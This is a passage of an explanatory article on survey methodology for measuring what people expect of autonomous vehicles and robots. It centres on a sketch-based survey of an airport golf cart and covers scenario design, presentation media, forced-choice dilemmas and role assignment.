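# Surveying what people expect of autonomous systems: sketched scenarios, assigned roles and the limits of stated preference

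## What these surveys measure, and the study used as an example

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless vehicle or a delivery robot, that chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Designers must decide how these machines should behave around other people, such as which side to pass on, how close to come and when to wait. Surveys are one way to find out what the public wants. Researchers describe or draw a situation, often on a web page, tell each participant to imagine being in it, and ask about several things the machine might do next.

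Most participants will have little or no experience of the machine. In February 2026, 5% of US adults said they had ridden in a driverless car and 93% said they never had, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) put the share who had at about 7%, from a survey of 8,567 adults at around the same time. Driverless cars have commercial services in a handful of cities, but machines that carry people through indoor crowds are newer. Falconer (2026), in *Changi Airport deploys autonomous wheelchairs to enhance accessibility and passenger experience*, reported in August that the Singapore airport had launched them, and Falconer (2026), in *Zurich Airport to trial self-driving wheelchairs to support passengers with reduced mobility*, described a trial of only four that November.

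Researchers survey people about autonomous systems they haven't met mostly because, if they waited, the systems would already be programmed. A survey also lets researchers compare behaviours that nobody should try out on real people, such as a cart steering around a running child. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues used a survey in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2021) partly because the COVID-19 pandemic ruled out in-person work with a real vehicle. They wanted to write navigation software for an autonomous golf cart that carries passengers through airport terminals and shopping malls, where people already drive such carts. They argued that the cart must avoid hitting anyone and must also make the people on and around it feel safe. Researchers call this perceived safety, meaning how safe a person says they feel, as distinct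 from the measured risk of harm.

A concourse has no lanes or highway code, so the designers can't look the answer up. It resembles what planners call shared space, where people and vehicles mix without lanes, kerbs or signals to separate them. According to *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024), social norms replace traffic rules there, and autonomous vehicles will need to adapt to those norms to be accepted. Someone therefore has to find out what the norms are.

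In the Pew Research Center survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, against 5% of people who hadn't. Some of that gap is presumably self-selection, since nervous people are less likely to take a ride. But answers from people without experience may also change soon after they gain some.

### Four things people mean by "expect"

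If a woman walking through an airport hears an autonomous golf cart come up behind her, she may predict that it will push through the crowd. She may also think it should stay back, because the people on foot were there first, and wish it would take another corridor. She may still be willing to step aside if it pushes through slowly and leaves a bit of room. If a survey asks what she expects of the cart, she could give any of these four answers.

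A belief about what a machine or person will do is a predictive expectation, and a belief about what it ought to do is a normative expectation. Neither is the same as liking or tolerating what it does. One sketch in the golf-cart survey showed the cart stuck behind a walker, with other people on one side and pylons on the other. Most participants who imagined being that walker chose to get out of the way. In these participants' explanations, Golchoubian and colleagues counted seven mentions of feeling uncomfortable or anxious at being followed, seven of letting a faster vehicle overtake, six of the risk of getting hit, and only two of the cart having the right of way. Someone who saw only the choices could easily conclude that participants who moved out of fear had willingly given way.

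Consumer researchers have worked for decades on the same problem with a hotel guest's "expectations". *The Nature and Determinants of Customer Expectations of Service* (Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman, 1993) cites a 1977 scheme by Miller with four kinds: expected, ideal, deserved and minimum tolerable. These correspond fairly well to predicting, liking, thinking right and putting up with. "Deserved" fits least well, because for Miller it reflected what customers felt their own outlay had earned them. A walker in a concourse has paid the cart's operator nothing but still has views about what it owes her.

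Zeithaml and colleagues built their own model from 16 focus groups, with three levels of expectation. Predicted service is what customers think they will get, desired service is what they hope for, and adequate service is the least they will accept. They called the gap between desired and adequate service the zone of tolerance, and proposed that it changes size mainly because the adequate level moves. In a storm, for example, people accept worse service but still hope for the same service as before. If that carries over to carts, a crowded terminal might change what walkers tolerate but not what they want, so a survey about one would be a poor guide to the other.

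Their "desired" level also blends what customers think *can* be with what they think *should* be. That is probably harmless for hotels, but less so for a vehicle in a crowd, whose rider may want it to hurry while believing that it shouldn't.

Researchers also mix these meanings. In *The Delineation and Interactions of Normative and Predictive Expectations in Customer Satisfaction*, Meirovich and Little reviewed the marketing literature and found respected authors switching between "will" expectations and "should" expectations within a single article. One paper they cite defines customer delight as exceeding expectations without making clear which kind. According to Meirovich and Little, predictions rise or fall with each encounter, while standards are more stable and tend to rise over the years. If a survey finds that people "expect" more of delivery robots than they did five years ago, the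 robots may have improved, or people may have become harder to please. Researchers can't tell which from answers to a question that mixes the two meanings.

A single questionnaire can contain several kinds of answer, and Batur and Pendyala's survey has three that are compatible with each other. Roughly a quarter of respondents said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one because they trusted it to stop, which is a prediction. Three quarters wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, which is a wish, and 22% said they would feel comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

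### What others do, and what others think right

*A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) makes a distinction that matters for any discussion of norms. It distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one should do. A person's own view of what should be done is a third kind of belief, called a personal normative belief.

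"Normative expectation" has two conflicting senses. For Bicchieri it is a belief about what other people think is right, while the "should" expectation of the marketing literature is the person's own view. The second sense is more useful for most surveys about machines, so "normative expectation" used alone means the person's own view, and Bicchieri's sense is more clearly described as a belief about what others think is right.

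In *Hand Hygiene Social Norms Among Healthcare Workers During Early COVID-19*, 89.9% of respondents agreed that they should always clean their hands before touching a patient. On average, they thought that about nine in ten health workers in their area agreed and about seven in ten did it. Each of these numbers requires a separate question. *Nurses’ Attitudes and Clinical Judgment on Skin Disinfection Before Subcutaneous Injection* asks whether nurses should always disinfect the skin, whether most nurses around the respondent think so, and whether most of them do. For a cart, the equivalent statements would be something like "carts should stay behind walkers", "most people in this terminal think carts should stay behind walkers" and "most carts here do stay behind walkers". The third is nearly impossible to assess if the terminal has no carts yet.

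Surveys ask people to guess what others think because these guesses can be badly wrong and affect what people do. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri cites a study of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), beliefs about what others think is right often affect behaviour when a person's own normative beliefs don't.

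On this account, a social norm exists when people prefer to follow a rule if others follow it and think it should be followed. A convention requires only that people prefer to follow the rule if others do. Bicchieri and colleagues give the example of driving on the right, which drivers do because everyone else does and they want to avoid crashing, whatever anyone thinks of them. Which side a cart overtakes on looks like a convention, so a designer could probably get it right by copying local habit. Shoving through a group of people seems likely to draw disapproval, so the designer needs to know what people think about it.

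By that standard, the golf-cart paper uses "social norms" more loosely in its title. Golchoubian and colleagues asked participants what they preferred and how safe they would feel, not what they believed other people do or approve of. The results are still useful, but they describe something closer to behaviour that many people say they would like.

### The basic vocabulary of a survey

Stated preference is what people say they would choose or like in a described situation, and revealed preference is what their actual choices show. Behaviour on its own is ambiguous, so revealed preference can't simply replace stated preference. Bicchieri points out that nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, and would do so whether or not others did, so a researcher who only watched could mistake a private habit for a shared rule. The walker who steps aside shows that she would rather not be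 hit, but a researcher has to ask her whether she objects.

The described situation is a vignette, a short description in words or pictures that respondents judge. Bicchieri and colleagues like this method because vignettes imitate an experiment where a real one isn't feasible. The researcher changes one detail and sees whether the answers change. A sketched scenario is a vignette presented as a simple drawing, often from above, with the possible behaviours marked on it.

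Researchers can vary details between subjects or within subjects. A between-subjects factor differs from one participant to another. For example, half of them might answer as pedestrians and half as passengers. With a within-subjects factor, each participant sees several versions, so the same person rates the cart stopping, slowing down and swerving. The within-subjects comparison is more sensitive because a participant's tendency to give low marks affects every version and cancels out when the versions are compared. But participants can see what the researcher is varying, and may exaggerate the differences to be helpful. A between-subjects comparison hides the contrast but needs more people, since two groups always differ a little by chance.

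### The golf-cart survey

Golchoubian and colleagues, the others being Nasser Lashgarian Azad and Kerstin Dautenhahn, all worked at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They presented the survey at a conference on human-agent interaction in Nagoya in November 2021. They had three research questions:

- Are there general patterns in how people, as pedestrians or as passengers, expect the cart to behave in a place like a mall or a terminal?
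- To feel safe, do people in the pedestrian role expect the cart to follow something like road traffic rules when it passes or overtakes, even though the place isn't a road?
- How safe and comfortable do people feel when the cart negotiates with them for space, will they let it through, and who do they think has priority?

"Expect" has several meanings in that list, and the second question ties it to feeling safe, which is different from predicting or approving. The researchers called the study exploratory and stated no hypotheses, which is reasonable for a subject with little earlier work. But with so many comparisons available, some will look interesting by chance, so the results are hypotheses for a later study to test.

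The final data came from 116 people in the United States and Canada, whom the researchers recruited online. A random draw told 57 of them to imagine being a pedestrian near the cart and 59 to imagine riding on it. Everyone saw photographs of real indoor carts, read that this one was electric with a top speed of 9.5 miles per hour, and then worked through nine sketched scenarios with two to five behaviours in each. Role was the between-subjects factor and the cart's behaviour the within-subjects factor. The scenarios of Golchoubian and colleagues were these:

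| | Situation | Main behaviours on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cart behind one walker | Overtake on the left; overtake on the right; follow |
| 2 | Cart and one walker passing | Pass on the left; pass on the right; wait for the walker to clear the path |
| 3 | Cart stuck behind a walker, no free space beside them | As pedestrian: move right, move left, keep straight or pay no attention. As passenger: expect that walker to move, expect others to move, or follow |
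| 4 | Corridor, everyone walking one way | Cart keeps to the left, the right or the middle |
| 5 | Cart behind a group walking its way | Follow the group; request a way through |
| 6 | Walker approaching at a right angle | Stop; slow down; swerve at the same speed; carry on; signal and carry on |
| 7 | Corridor, people walking both ways | Follow the group going the cart's way; open a passage left, right or middle |
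| 8 | Cart about to turn | Movement alone; flashing lights; path projected on the floor |
| 9 | Child nearby | Stop and wait; slow down and steer around |

In scenarios 3, 4 and 7, participants ticked every option they preferred. In the other six, they rated how safe each behaviour would make them feel.

The two roles disagreed on some points but shared several preferences. In the two-way corridor, both groups strongly preferred the cart to follow the people already walking its way rather than open its own passage, and behind a one-way group they rated following as safer than requesting a way through. When a walker approached from the side, they rated both stopping and slowing down as safer than changing path at full speed. A cart that took priority felt safer if it signalled first, and before a turn they preferred either flashing lights or a projected path to movement alone. Near a child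 they wanted the cart to stop completely, which they rated as both safer and more intelligent than slowing down and steering around the child. Children were also the most common general worry about the carts, ahead of not hearing one approach.

Only in Scenario 5 did the researchers separate some of the senses of "expect". Participants rated, among other things, whether each behaviour was appropriate, whether they felt comfortable with it and whether it was unexpected. People in the pedestrian role found it clearly more unexpected for the cart to request a way through than to follow them, but they didn't rate the request as significantly less appropriate or less comfortable. With 57 people, the study could have missed a real difference in those two ratings. Still, the result hints that surprise and disapproval don't always go together for a cart, just as they don't for a hotel.

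The finding about traffic rules is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the one-way corridor, participants who wanted the cart on the left mostly cited the road rule that faster vehicles keep or overtake on the left (37 mentions). Some who wanted it on the right also cited a road rule, and people in both roles reasoned this way. But only the pedestrians showed a statistically significant preference for left over right, while the passengers were clear only that the cart shouldn't go up the middle. With a single walker, neither role preferred one side.

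Golchoubian and colleagues suspect that participants were applying habits from the street, where they normally meet motor vehicles. This fits Bicchieri's account, in which people in an unfamiliar setting recall a similar situation and apply its rule. If so, the answers depend on what the drawing reminded participants of, and a machine that looked more like a wheelchair than a car might have led them to apply different rules.

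From all this the researchers drew five tentative norms for a cart in a crowd:

1. Near a group, follow the usual traffic rules: overtake on the left and pass on the right.
2. Keep the cart's path apart from pedestrians as far as possible.
3. Signal intentions explicitly, with sound and light.
4. Avoid collisions by changing speed, not by steering aside.
5. Stop completely for a child who is running about, and don't try to go around.

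They add that participants in both roles perceived these behaviours as safer. That is fair for the last two behaviours and, as far as lights go, for the third. Sound appeared only in combination with a visual signal, so these data don't show what a beep alone would do. The evidence for the first two comes largely from the one-way corridor, where participants ticked preferences but didn't rate safety. Oddly, following the flow of walkers didn't get its own entry, though it had some of the clearest support in the survey.

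## Choosing and drawing the scenarios

Participants in the golf-cart survey could react only to what its nine sketches showed. No sketch showed a cart reversing into a queue, for example, so the survey could not record whether people would object to that. Researchers preparing a survey like this have to find the situations that matter, list what the machine might do in each, draw them, and test the drawings on a few people. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair later, because a confusing sketch still produces a full set of normal-looking answers.

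### Finding the situations

Scenarios can come from injury records, earlier experiments, watching people or asking them. Golchoubian and colleagues described their nine scenarios as common interactions. Several resemble behaviour in research they cite, such as a robot asking people to let it through, or crowds forming lanes when people walk in both directions. They don't mention watching human-driven carts in a real terminal, which would have been an obvious source but hardly practical during the pandemic.

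Participants worried about not hearing the cart approach, but no sketch dealt with a cart that the walker hadn't noticed, so the list of scenarios had at least one gap. A question about general worries would be more useful in a pilot, when there is still time to draw another sketch.

People asked about a product they have never used tend to overrate it or struggle to say anything specific. Pettersson (2017), in *Travelling from Fascination to New Meanings*, tried to avoid these problems by having people act. Pettersson, who worked at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, placed 11 Los Angeles commuters, one at a time, inside the outline of a car on the floor. She asked each about their present commute, then guided them as they acted out the same trip in an autonomous car, from getting ready to leaving the driveway. They could also draw controls and move or remove the seats. A session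 typically lasted an hour and a half.

Participants drew swivelling seats and a steering wheel that tilted away, and one wanted a "kill switch" that would return the car to manual control. They often compared taking back control to the end of a long flight, when lights and announcements prepare passengers for landing. They also expected to be alert on their first few rides and to relax later. This matters for writing scenarios because the golf-cart sketches left open whether the walker was new to the carts or used to them.

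Eleven people are too few to show how common an expectation is. The recruiters also favoured early adopters who could express themselves well, and a car designer sat in the room taking notes, which probably discouraged participants from being openly hostile to the idea. These limits matter little if the aim is to collect situations, since a survey can later check how many people care about each. But Pettersson's method covered only people inside the vehicle. To study people walking near a cart in a terminal, researchers could tape a corridor onto the floor and push a trolley up behind participants as they walk.

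Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, used material from a workshop in an online survey. The workshop participants imagined being the driver of an autonomous car in two situations. On a busy highway, another car cut in dangerously from the right. On an empty suburban street, their own car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. Participants used sticky notes and a flip chart to design the display they would want. One of the two resulting displays was sparse, like a satnav, and the other showed everything the car was processing. The researchers then presented the same two situations to 206 people online, with one display or the other.

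The workshop supplied the displays, but the researchers had already chosen the situations. Online, the display made no statistically significant difference to how participants moved between leaving the car alone, staying alert and taking over, but the situation made a large difference. At the start of the suburban drive, 89.8% were happy to leave most of the driving to the car, compared with 63.5% at the start of the highway drive. If that is typical, researchers should choose situations at least as carefully as the features they vary within them.

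### Listing what the machine might do

A preference stated in a survey is relative to the other options listed. Participants who wanted the cart to stop for a child could only compare stopping with steering around them. They might have been just as happy with a cart that crept along at a distance. The three tick-box scenarios had an "other" option where participants could suggest such alternatives, but the scenarios with safety ratings did not.

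Options should also differ in one respect at a time. In the right-angle scenario, carrying on with a signal and carrying on without one make a good pair, because the signal is the main difference between them. Steering aside is harder to interpret, because the cart in that option also kept its speed. The researchers advise changing speed rather than steering, but participants may have disliked that the cart didn't slow down, not that it steered. A cart that slowed and steered would have helped to separate the two explanations.

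A simple precaution is to draw up a grid with columns for keeping speed, slowing and stopping, and rows for going straight and steering aside, so that any combination left out is left out deliberately. Covering more combinations makes the survey longer, and the golf-cart survey already took participants 24 minutes on average.

### What a view from above leaves out

A plain sketch from above gives every participant the same layout, without faces, clothes or vehicle brands that might sway them. The researcher can move a cart from the left of a corridor to the right and change nothing else, whereas two photographs would also differ in lighting and passers-by. Perlongo (2017), in *Survey*, described a British questionnaire about driverless cars whose drawings were similarly plain, with grey tones and nondescript figures. Participants could also listen to each question.

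The drawback is that participants then have to imagine whatever the sketches leave out. Golchoubian and colleagues wrote that their sketches could convey little about the surroundings, the cart's speed and size, or its design and lights. They thought the most important omissions were depth and time. They also doubted whether people looking down at an abstract drawing had pictured a space without lanes, or had pictured themselves as the right person in it, even though the sketch showed which person that was. The instructions included photographs of real carts and a top speed, but participants had to keep these in mind through nine scenarios.

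Participants said they would worry more about a cart coming from behind than from the front or side. But the sketches showed the scene from the ceiling rather than at eye level, so participants could clearly see the cart behind the walker. A real walker might learn of it from a hum, a beep or somebody else's expression. A sketch also shows a single moment, so a participant who approves of the cart following her may be imagining it doing so for five seconds or for the whole length of the terminal.

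The overhead viewpoint may have affected the survey's main finding, that people expect a cart to follow traffic rules, because a corridor seen from above looks a lot like a road in a driver's handbook. Researchers could check this by showing half the participants the same corridor at eye level and seeing whether those participants mention traffic rules less often.

### One sketch, many situations

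The right-angle scenario shows how much participants have to add. The sketch has a cart and a walker whose paths will cross. Before rating any of the five behaviours, a participant has to settle several facts:

- **Speed.** The cart's top speed of 9.5 miles per hour is about 4.2 metres per second, three times a normal walking pace. It might be going much slower in a crowd.
- **Distance.** From ten metres away, the cart reaches the crossing point in about 2.4 seconds at top speed and in about seven seconds at walking pace.
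- **Braking.** A gentle stop from top speed, losing 1.5 metres per second every second, takes about six metres. If the cart is three metres away, "stop" means braking hard enough to jolt the passengers.
- **Room.** Steering aside could leave a gap of two metres or of twenty centimetres.
- **Attention.** The walker may have seen the cart or may be reading her phone.
- **Other people.** Someone may be standing exactly where the cart would swerve.

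Two participants could therefore agree about how a cart should behave and still give "carry on" very different marks, because one imagined the cart ten metres away and the other three. Comparisons between behaviours are more reliable than the marks, since each participant presumably pictured the cart in roughly the same way for all five. But a programmer who learns that people prefer slowing down to swerving still doesn't know when the cart should start slowing down.

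Researchers can print the missing facts on the sketch, such as "walking pace, three seconds away". A better option is to vary the facts a programmer will need, for example by showing the same encounter at two, four and six seconds away. This multiplies the number of questions, so it only makes sense for a few scenarios.

### Trying the drawings out

Golchoubian and colleagues report no pretest of their sketches, and a pretest would probably have revealed problems with two of the scenarios. In one, the cart was stuck behind a walker who was supposed to have no free space beside her, yet participants in her position mostly moved right, towards the pylons. Their explanations include two mentions that the right was clear of people, five that the pylons were the tighter restriction, and seven that there was no room on either side. Participants evidently disagreed about whether a person could fit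 between the pylons.

The other was the one-way corridor, where participants cited road rules in favour of both sides. The researchers suspect that those who chose the right saw the cart as passing the walkers, whereas others saw it as overtaking them, so the two groups may have been judging different situations.

Testing the sketches on a dozen people would probably be enough to catch ambiguities. The researcher shows them each sketch without the questions and asks what is happening, how fast everything is moving, which figure they are and what will happen next. If they describe different events, the sketch needs redrawing. The wording needs testing too. In *Autonomy bias*, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024) chose "self-driving vehicles" because people in their pilot understood it more easily than "driverless", "autonomous" or "automated".

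Image generators make pretests more important because they add details that nobody requested, and some of these may affect the answers. Tanevska and colleagues used a generator to produce views from the driver's seat, which look far more realistic than line drawings. They checked that participants had understood the levels of automation, but report no check on what people saw in the pictures.

A 2024 project used AI tools to make clips of service robots for a survey, and the team had to fix unintended elements in the early images by hand. The video tool also kept showing a robot moving backwards when the prompt said forwards, which the team fixed by asking for "backward". Anyone would notice that mistake, but a slightly too narrow gap between a cart and a child is much easier to miss.

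### Words, pictures, video and virtual reality

Text is the cheapest medium to produce, and it can state a speed or distance exactly. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, a paper on moral judgement in traffic simulations, text lacks the cues people rely on in real situations and may stir little emotion. The paper adds that readers with different backgrounds interpret text differently, and that small changes of wording can shift their answers. A photograph adds appearance and eye level. Video adds movement and timing, and virtual reality adds depth and the ability to look around. Each leaves participants less to imagine but is harder to produce and alter.

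Whether the medium changes the answers seems to depend on the question. In an early robot study, *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, Woods, Walters and colleagues had people experience a robot fetching an object both live and on video. Agreement between the two sets of answers was moderate to high, though the researchers didn't think video could replace live trials.

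In a larger follow-up, a robot brought snacks to 42 people in a rented flat, and the same people watched clips of it approaching an actor. At a table, they felt most comfortable when it came from the front left or front right and least comfortable when it came from behind, both live and on video. They thought the frontal approaches were more efficient on video, but had no clear preference in person. Only 21 people took part in each scenario, so the study could have missed modest differences. Everyone did both the live and video versions, so some may have repeated their earlier answers.

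*Effect of scenario media on human-robot interaction evaluation* (Xu, Ng and colleagues, 2012) compared text, video and live interaction with social robots and found that the medium changed several ratings of acceptance. In the 2024 clips of service robots, supermarket robots seemed slightly more human than they had in still images, while restaurant and delivery robots seemed about the same.

The biggest gaps between responses in text and in virtual reality come from moral dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing one man to his death would save several other people. In *Virtual Morality*, 10% of participants who read about it said they would push him, but 63.3% of those who faced it in virtual reality did. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* includes a 40-person experiment on the related trolley dilemma. In text, 76% sacrificed one person to save more people, compared with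 95% in virtual reality.

*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) found much smaller differences for traffic dilemmas. In the first study, 85 people drove towards two obstacles, usually people or animals, and chose which to spare. About half wore a headset and had roughly four seconds to decide, while the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw both a rendered street and a bare version with words in place of figures. Across the conditions of this study and a second one with 93 people, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%.

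The main exception was that participants in the second study valued elderly people more in the rendered street. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that participants who read only the word "elderly" may have reduced the person to their age, or that the rendered figures may have looked younger than intended. A pretest could have checked how old the figures looked.

They also suggest why traffic dilemmas might be more stable than the footbridge dilemma. Philosophers designed the footbridge to set moral principles against each other, whereas traffic is closer to daily life, so people may rely on judgements they already hold. This is slightly encouraging for golf-cart sketches, which show very ordinary encounters, but feeling safe near a cart is different from choosing whom to spare, and none of these comparisons tested a sketch drawn from above.

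A more realistic method can let researchers observe less of the behaviour they want to study. *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving* compared video, virtual reality and a "Wizard of Oz" car, which has a human driver but appears to drive itself. For safety, the researchers didn't let anyone cross the road in front of the real car, but some participants could walk across the virtual road, though people may not cross virtual streets as they cross real ones. For a cart, it seems sensible to use sketches to narrow down a long list of behaviours, then make videos or virtual scenes for the few where people's answers depend on speed and timing.

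### Forced choices and the Moral Machine

The best-known survey with schematic drawings is the Moral Machine, an MIT website that collected millions of decisions about driverless cars. Each visitor saw thirteen dilemmas, shown in simple drawings from above, in which a car had to stay on course or swerve, and people or animals would die either way. According to Sütfeld and colleagues' summary of the results, visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who were obeying the law, were physically fit or had higher social status.

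Critics object that no real car faces such a choice, because it can't reliably recognise an executive or know for certain who will die, and it can usually brake. A visitor with no preference still had to pick a side, so the data can't distinguish firm views from indifference. Some critics add that an average preference isn't the same as a moral truth. A German government ethics commission ruled out considering age or gender at all.

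The researchers who ran the survey conceded that the certainty in its scenarios was technologically unrealistic, but said they needed it to keep the project manageable. Some of them also accepted that the problems on real roads are statistical. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room moves slightly closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts a small risk from one person to another.

This is a fair defence of using the Moral Machine to find out which features sway people, because changing one feature at a time requires very bare scenarios, but it does little to justify programming cars to follow the results.

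In November 2021, researchers gave 406 people eight dilemmas with more realistic drawings and a third answer, "no preference". About half had only 15 seconds per dilemma, a limit the researchers chose after 15 people in a pretest took 15.5 seconds on average. Participants wanted the car to swerve in 62.5% of answers and to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. Time pressure made them more likely to choose swerving. They still favoured larger groups and people obeying the lights.

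The Moral Machine's main preferences weren't just products of the forced choice, but forcing people to choose probably made some preferences look more widespread than they were. It is hard to say by how much, because every participant had the third option and the only comparison is with older surveys, which also used different drawings. "No preference" is also ambiguous, since it could mean indifference or a refusal to decide who dies.

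The effect of time pressure also varies between studies. Sütfeld and colleagues found no systematic change with limits of about four seconds. Limits of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened preferences about age, perhaps because participants misidentified the figures, but didn't affect how inclined people were to change lanes.

The golf-cart survey avoided the worst of this. Nobody dies in its sketches, and in the one-way corridor participants could tick "no preference".

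### Comparing the machine with a human driver

The golf-cart survey can't separate reactions to an *autonomous* cart from reactions to any cart. Most people would want a cart to stop for a running child, for example, whoever was driving. Golchoubian and colleagues suggested that a later study compare autonomous and human-driven carts in the same scenarios. Their closest comparison was a question about two people walking past each other. Participants clearly preferred to pass on the right, a preference that didn't show up when they met the cart alone. But a cart is also bigger and faster than a person, so the difference may have had nothing to do with the absence of a driver.

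Testing this with real vehicles is awkward. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, 24 people encountered an ordinary car and a Wizard of Oz car on a closed road. According to Gill and colleagues, the researchers didn't tell them which was which, and only 40% said they could tell the difference.

Gill and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, avoided the problem by deceiving participants. They picked eight clips, each 7 to 17 seconds long, from footage of Vancouver crosswalks without traffic lights. The clips showed pedestrians meeting dark, recent sedans that could plausibly have been self-driving, though all of them presumably had human drivers. Each participant in the online survey saw all eight clips, with a random four labelled as self-driving, and rated how well the car yielded and how safe and comfortable the pedestrian was. Since each clip carried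 each label for about half the participants, any consistent difference in ratings had to come from the label.

The final sample was 1,133 people, and the researchers dropped 42 from the analysis because the deception hadn't worked on them. It worked fairly well on the others, including 60 people who later claimed to have seen through it but had earlier reported differences in how the two kinds of car behaved.

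The researchers expressed the label's effect in passing time, the gap between one party leaving the point where their paths cross and the other arriving there. On average, a car labelled self-driving had to leave 0.4 seconds more than a human-driven one for participants to rate the pedestrian as equally comfortable, and 0.11 seconds more for them to rate the pedestrian as equally safe. This "autonomy bias" is statistically significant but small. In earlier work by the same group, human-driven cars had to leave 1.2 seconds more than bicycles for equal comfort, so replacing a bicycle with a car had about three times the effect of labelling the car self-driving.

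The figures for how people differ call for more caution. Gill and colleagues classed 41% of the population as biased against self-driving cars by at least a second, 34% as biased in favour and 25% as roughly neutral. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to leave 3.7 extra seconds for 85% of people to feel as comfortable as they do with human drivers. But each participant rated only four clips under each label, so each person's estimate is very noisy. For comfort, only 13.5% of the individual estimates differed significantly from zero.

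A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that noise accounts for about 70% of the variance between people. Without it, the spread would shrink from 3.7 seconds to between 2 and 2.5, and many of the apparent sceptics and enthusiasts would be neutral. Noise doesn't inflate the average of 0.4 seconds in this way. Participants were also watching strangers cross, and might react more strongly if they were crossing themselves.

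This design would be easy to copy with sketches. A cart seen from above looks the same with or without a driver, so researchers would only have to change a sentence in the instructions. They would need more participants, though, because splitting the 57 in the pedestrian role would leave fewer than 30 in each group.

*Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2023), which covers the same survey, reports that a large majority of British Columbians wanted self-driving vehicles to be clearly identified. If a label alone can reduce comfort, labelling the vehicles might make the average pedestrian slightly less comfortable, at least until people get used to them.

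## Assigning participants to roles

If an autonomous cart clips someone in an airport terminal, the pedestrian may break an ankle, while the passenger probably only gets a jolt. The passenger also gets to the gate sooner when the cart pushes through a crowd, and the pedestrians gain nothing. If researchers ask how the cart should behave without specifying a role, some participants will answer as passengers and others as pedestrians, and the researchers can't tell who did which. Assigning roles avoids this by telling each participant whose position to imagine.

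Researchers usually assign roles at random because people who ride and people who walk differ in other ways. In a British survey, Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), in *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles*, found that women rated the risk from driverless cars about 0.8 points higher than men did on a seven-point scale, whether they imagined riding in one or walking near one. If another survey's pedestrian group were mostly women and its passenger group mostly men, the pedestrians would seem more worried even if the role made no difference. Random assignment spreads men and women roughly evenly across the groups, along with traits that nobody measured.

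### Three ways to fill the roles

In the golf-cart survey, each participant kept one role throughout. This hides the comparison from participants but requires more of them.

Alternatively, each participant can answer in both roles. This takes fewer people, but their second set of answers may depend on the first.

Hulse and colleagues used this design in 2016, when their final sample of 916 people rated the risk of an accident from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The same participants rated both kinds of car, and thought driverless cars would be somewhat riskier than ordinary cars to ride in (3.18 against 2.90) and somewhat safer to walk near (3.20 against 3.52). Both differences are small but statistically significant. Questions about driverless cars alone would have missed them, and the role would have seemed not to matter, because passengers and pedestrians gave those cars nearly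 the same score.

Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, had 32 people act as both passenger and pedestrian with a real automated car on a Spanish university campus. In each pair, one person sat in the front passenger seat while the other walked up to a crosswalk, and they swapped after a full set of runs. The car approached at 30 km/h and braked either gently from 40 metres away or harder from 20. In half the runs, it also communicated with the pedestrian through a light strip on the bumper and with the passenger through a screen. The car stopped in all these runs, but the researchers didn't tell participants it would, and they began with a separate run in which it didn't yield, so that crossing would still feel risky.

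People in both roles had more confidence in the car when it braked gently. The light strip raised pedestrians' confidence with either kind of braking, while the screen raised passengers' confidence only when the car braked hard. The pedestrians' behaviour didn't entirely match their answers, because when the car braked hard, they reported more confidence with the strip on but didn't step into its lane any earlier.

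The study also checked whether the first role affects answers in the second, which is rare. Izquierdo and colleagues compared people who had been passengers first with people who had been pedestrians first. Questionnaire answers differed significantly in only two of 24 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The measurements of when people crossed did not differ significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but with about 16 people in each order, only a large effect would have shown up.

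Swapping roles has another drawback. After the experiment, 18 of the 32 participants had more confidence in using an autonomous vehicle and 24 had more confidence in meeting one on foot, with one person losing confidence in each case. By then everyone had taken both roles, so nobody can say whether riding in the car made people more comfortable about walking in front of it.

Researchers can also recruit people who already hold the role. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) analyses answers from over 1,200 people about how pedestrians and cyclists see autonomous vehicles in Pittsburgh, a city where companies test them. Pedestrians and cyclists there can draw on memory as well as imagination. But researchers can't randomly assign people to cycle to work, so any difference between cyclists' and drivers' answers may come from age, income or temperament rather than from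 the role.

The best design depends on the question. Random assignment shows how role affects answers among otherwise similar people, but not what the cart's actual riders want. Many of them presumably ride because they have trouble walking, and a healthy 30-year-old who imagines being a passenger may not think about how hard it would be to get off.

### What walkers and passengers wanted from the golf cart

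The roles differed most visibly when the cart was stuck behind a walker, with oncoming people on her left and pylons on her right. While most imagined walkers moved out of its way, participants in the passenger role mostly wanted the cart to stay behind her until it had room to overtake. Golchoubian and colleagues asked both groups why and counted the reasons. These were the main ones:

| Walker's reasons | Mentions | Passenger's reasons for staying behind | Mentions |
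|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right doesn't disturb the people on the left | 14 | It is the safest option | 22 |
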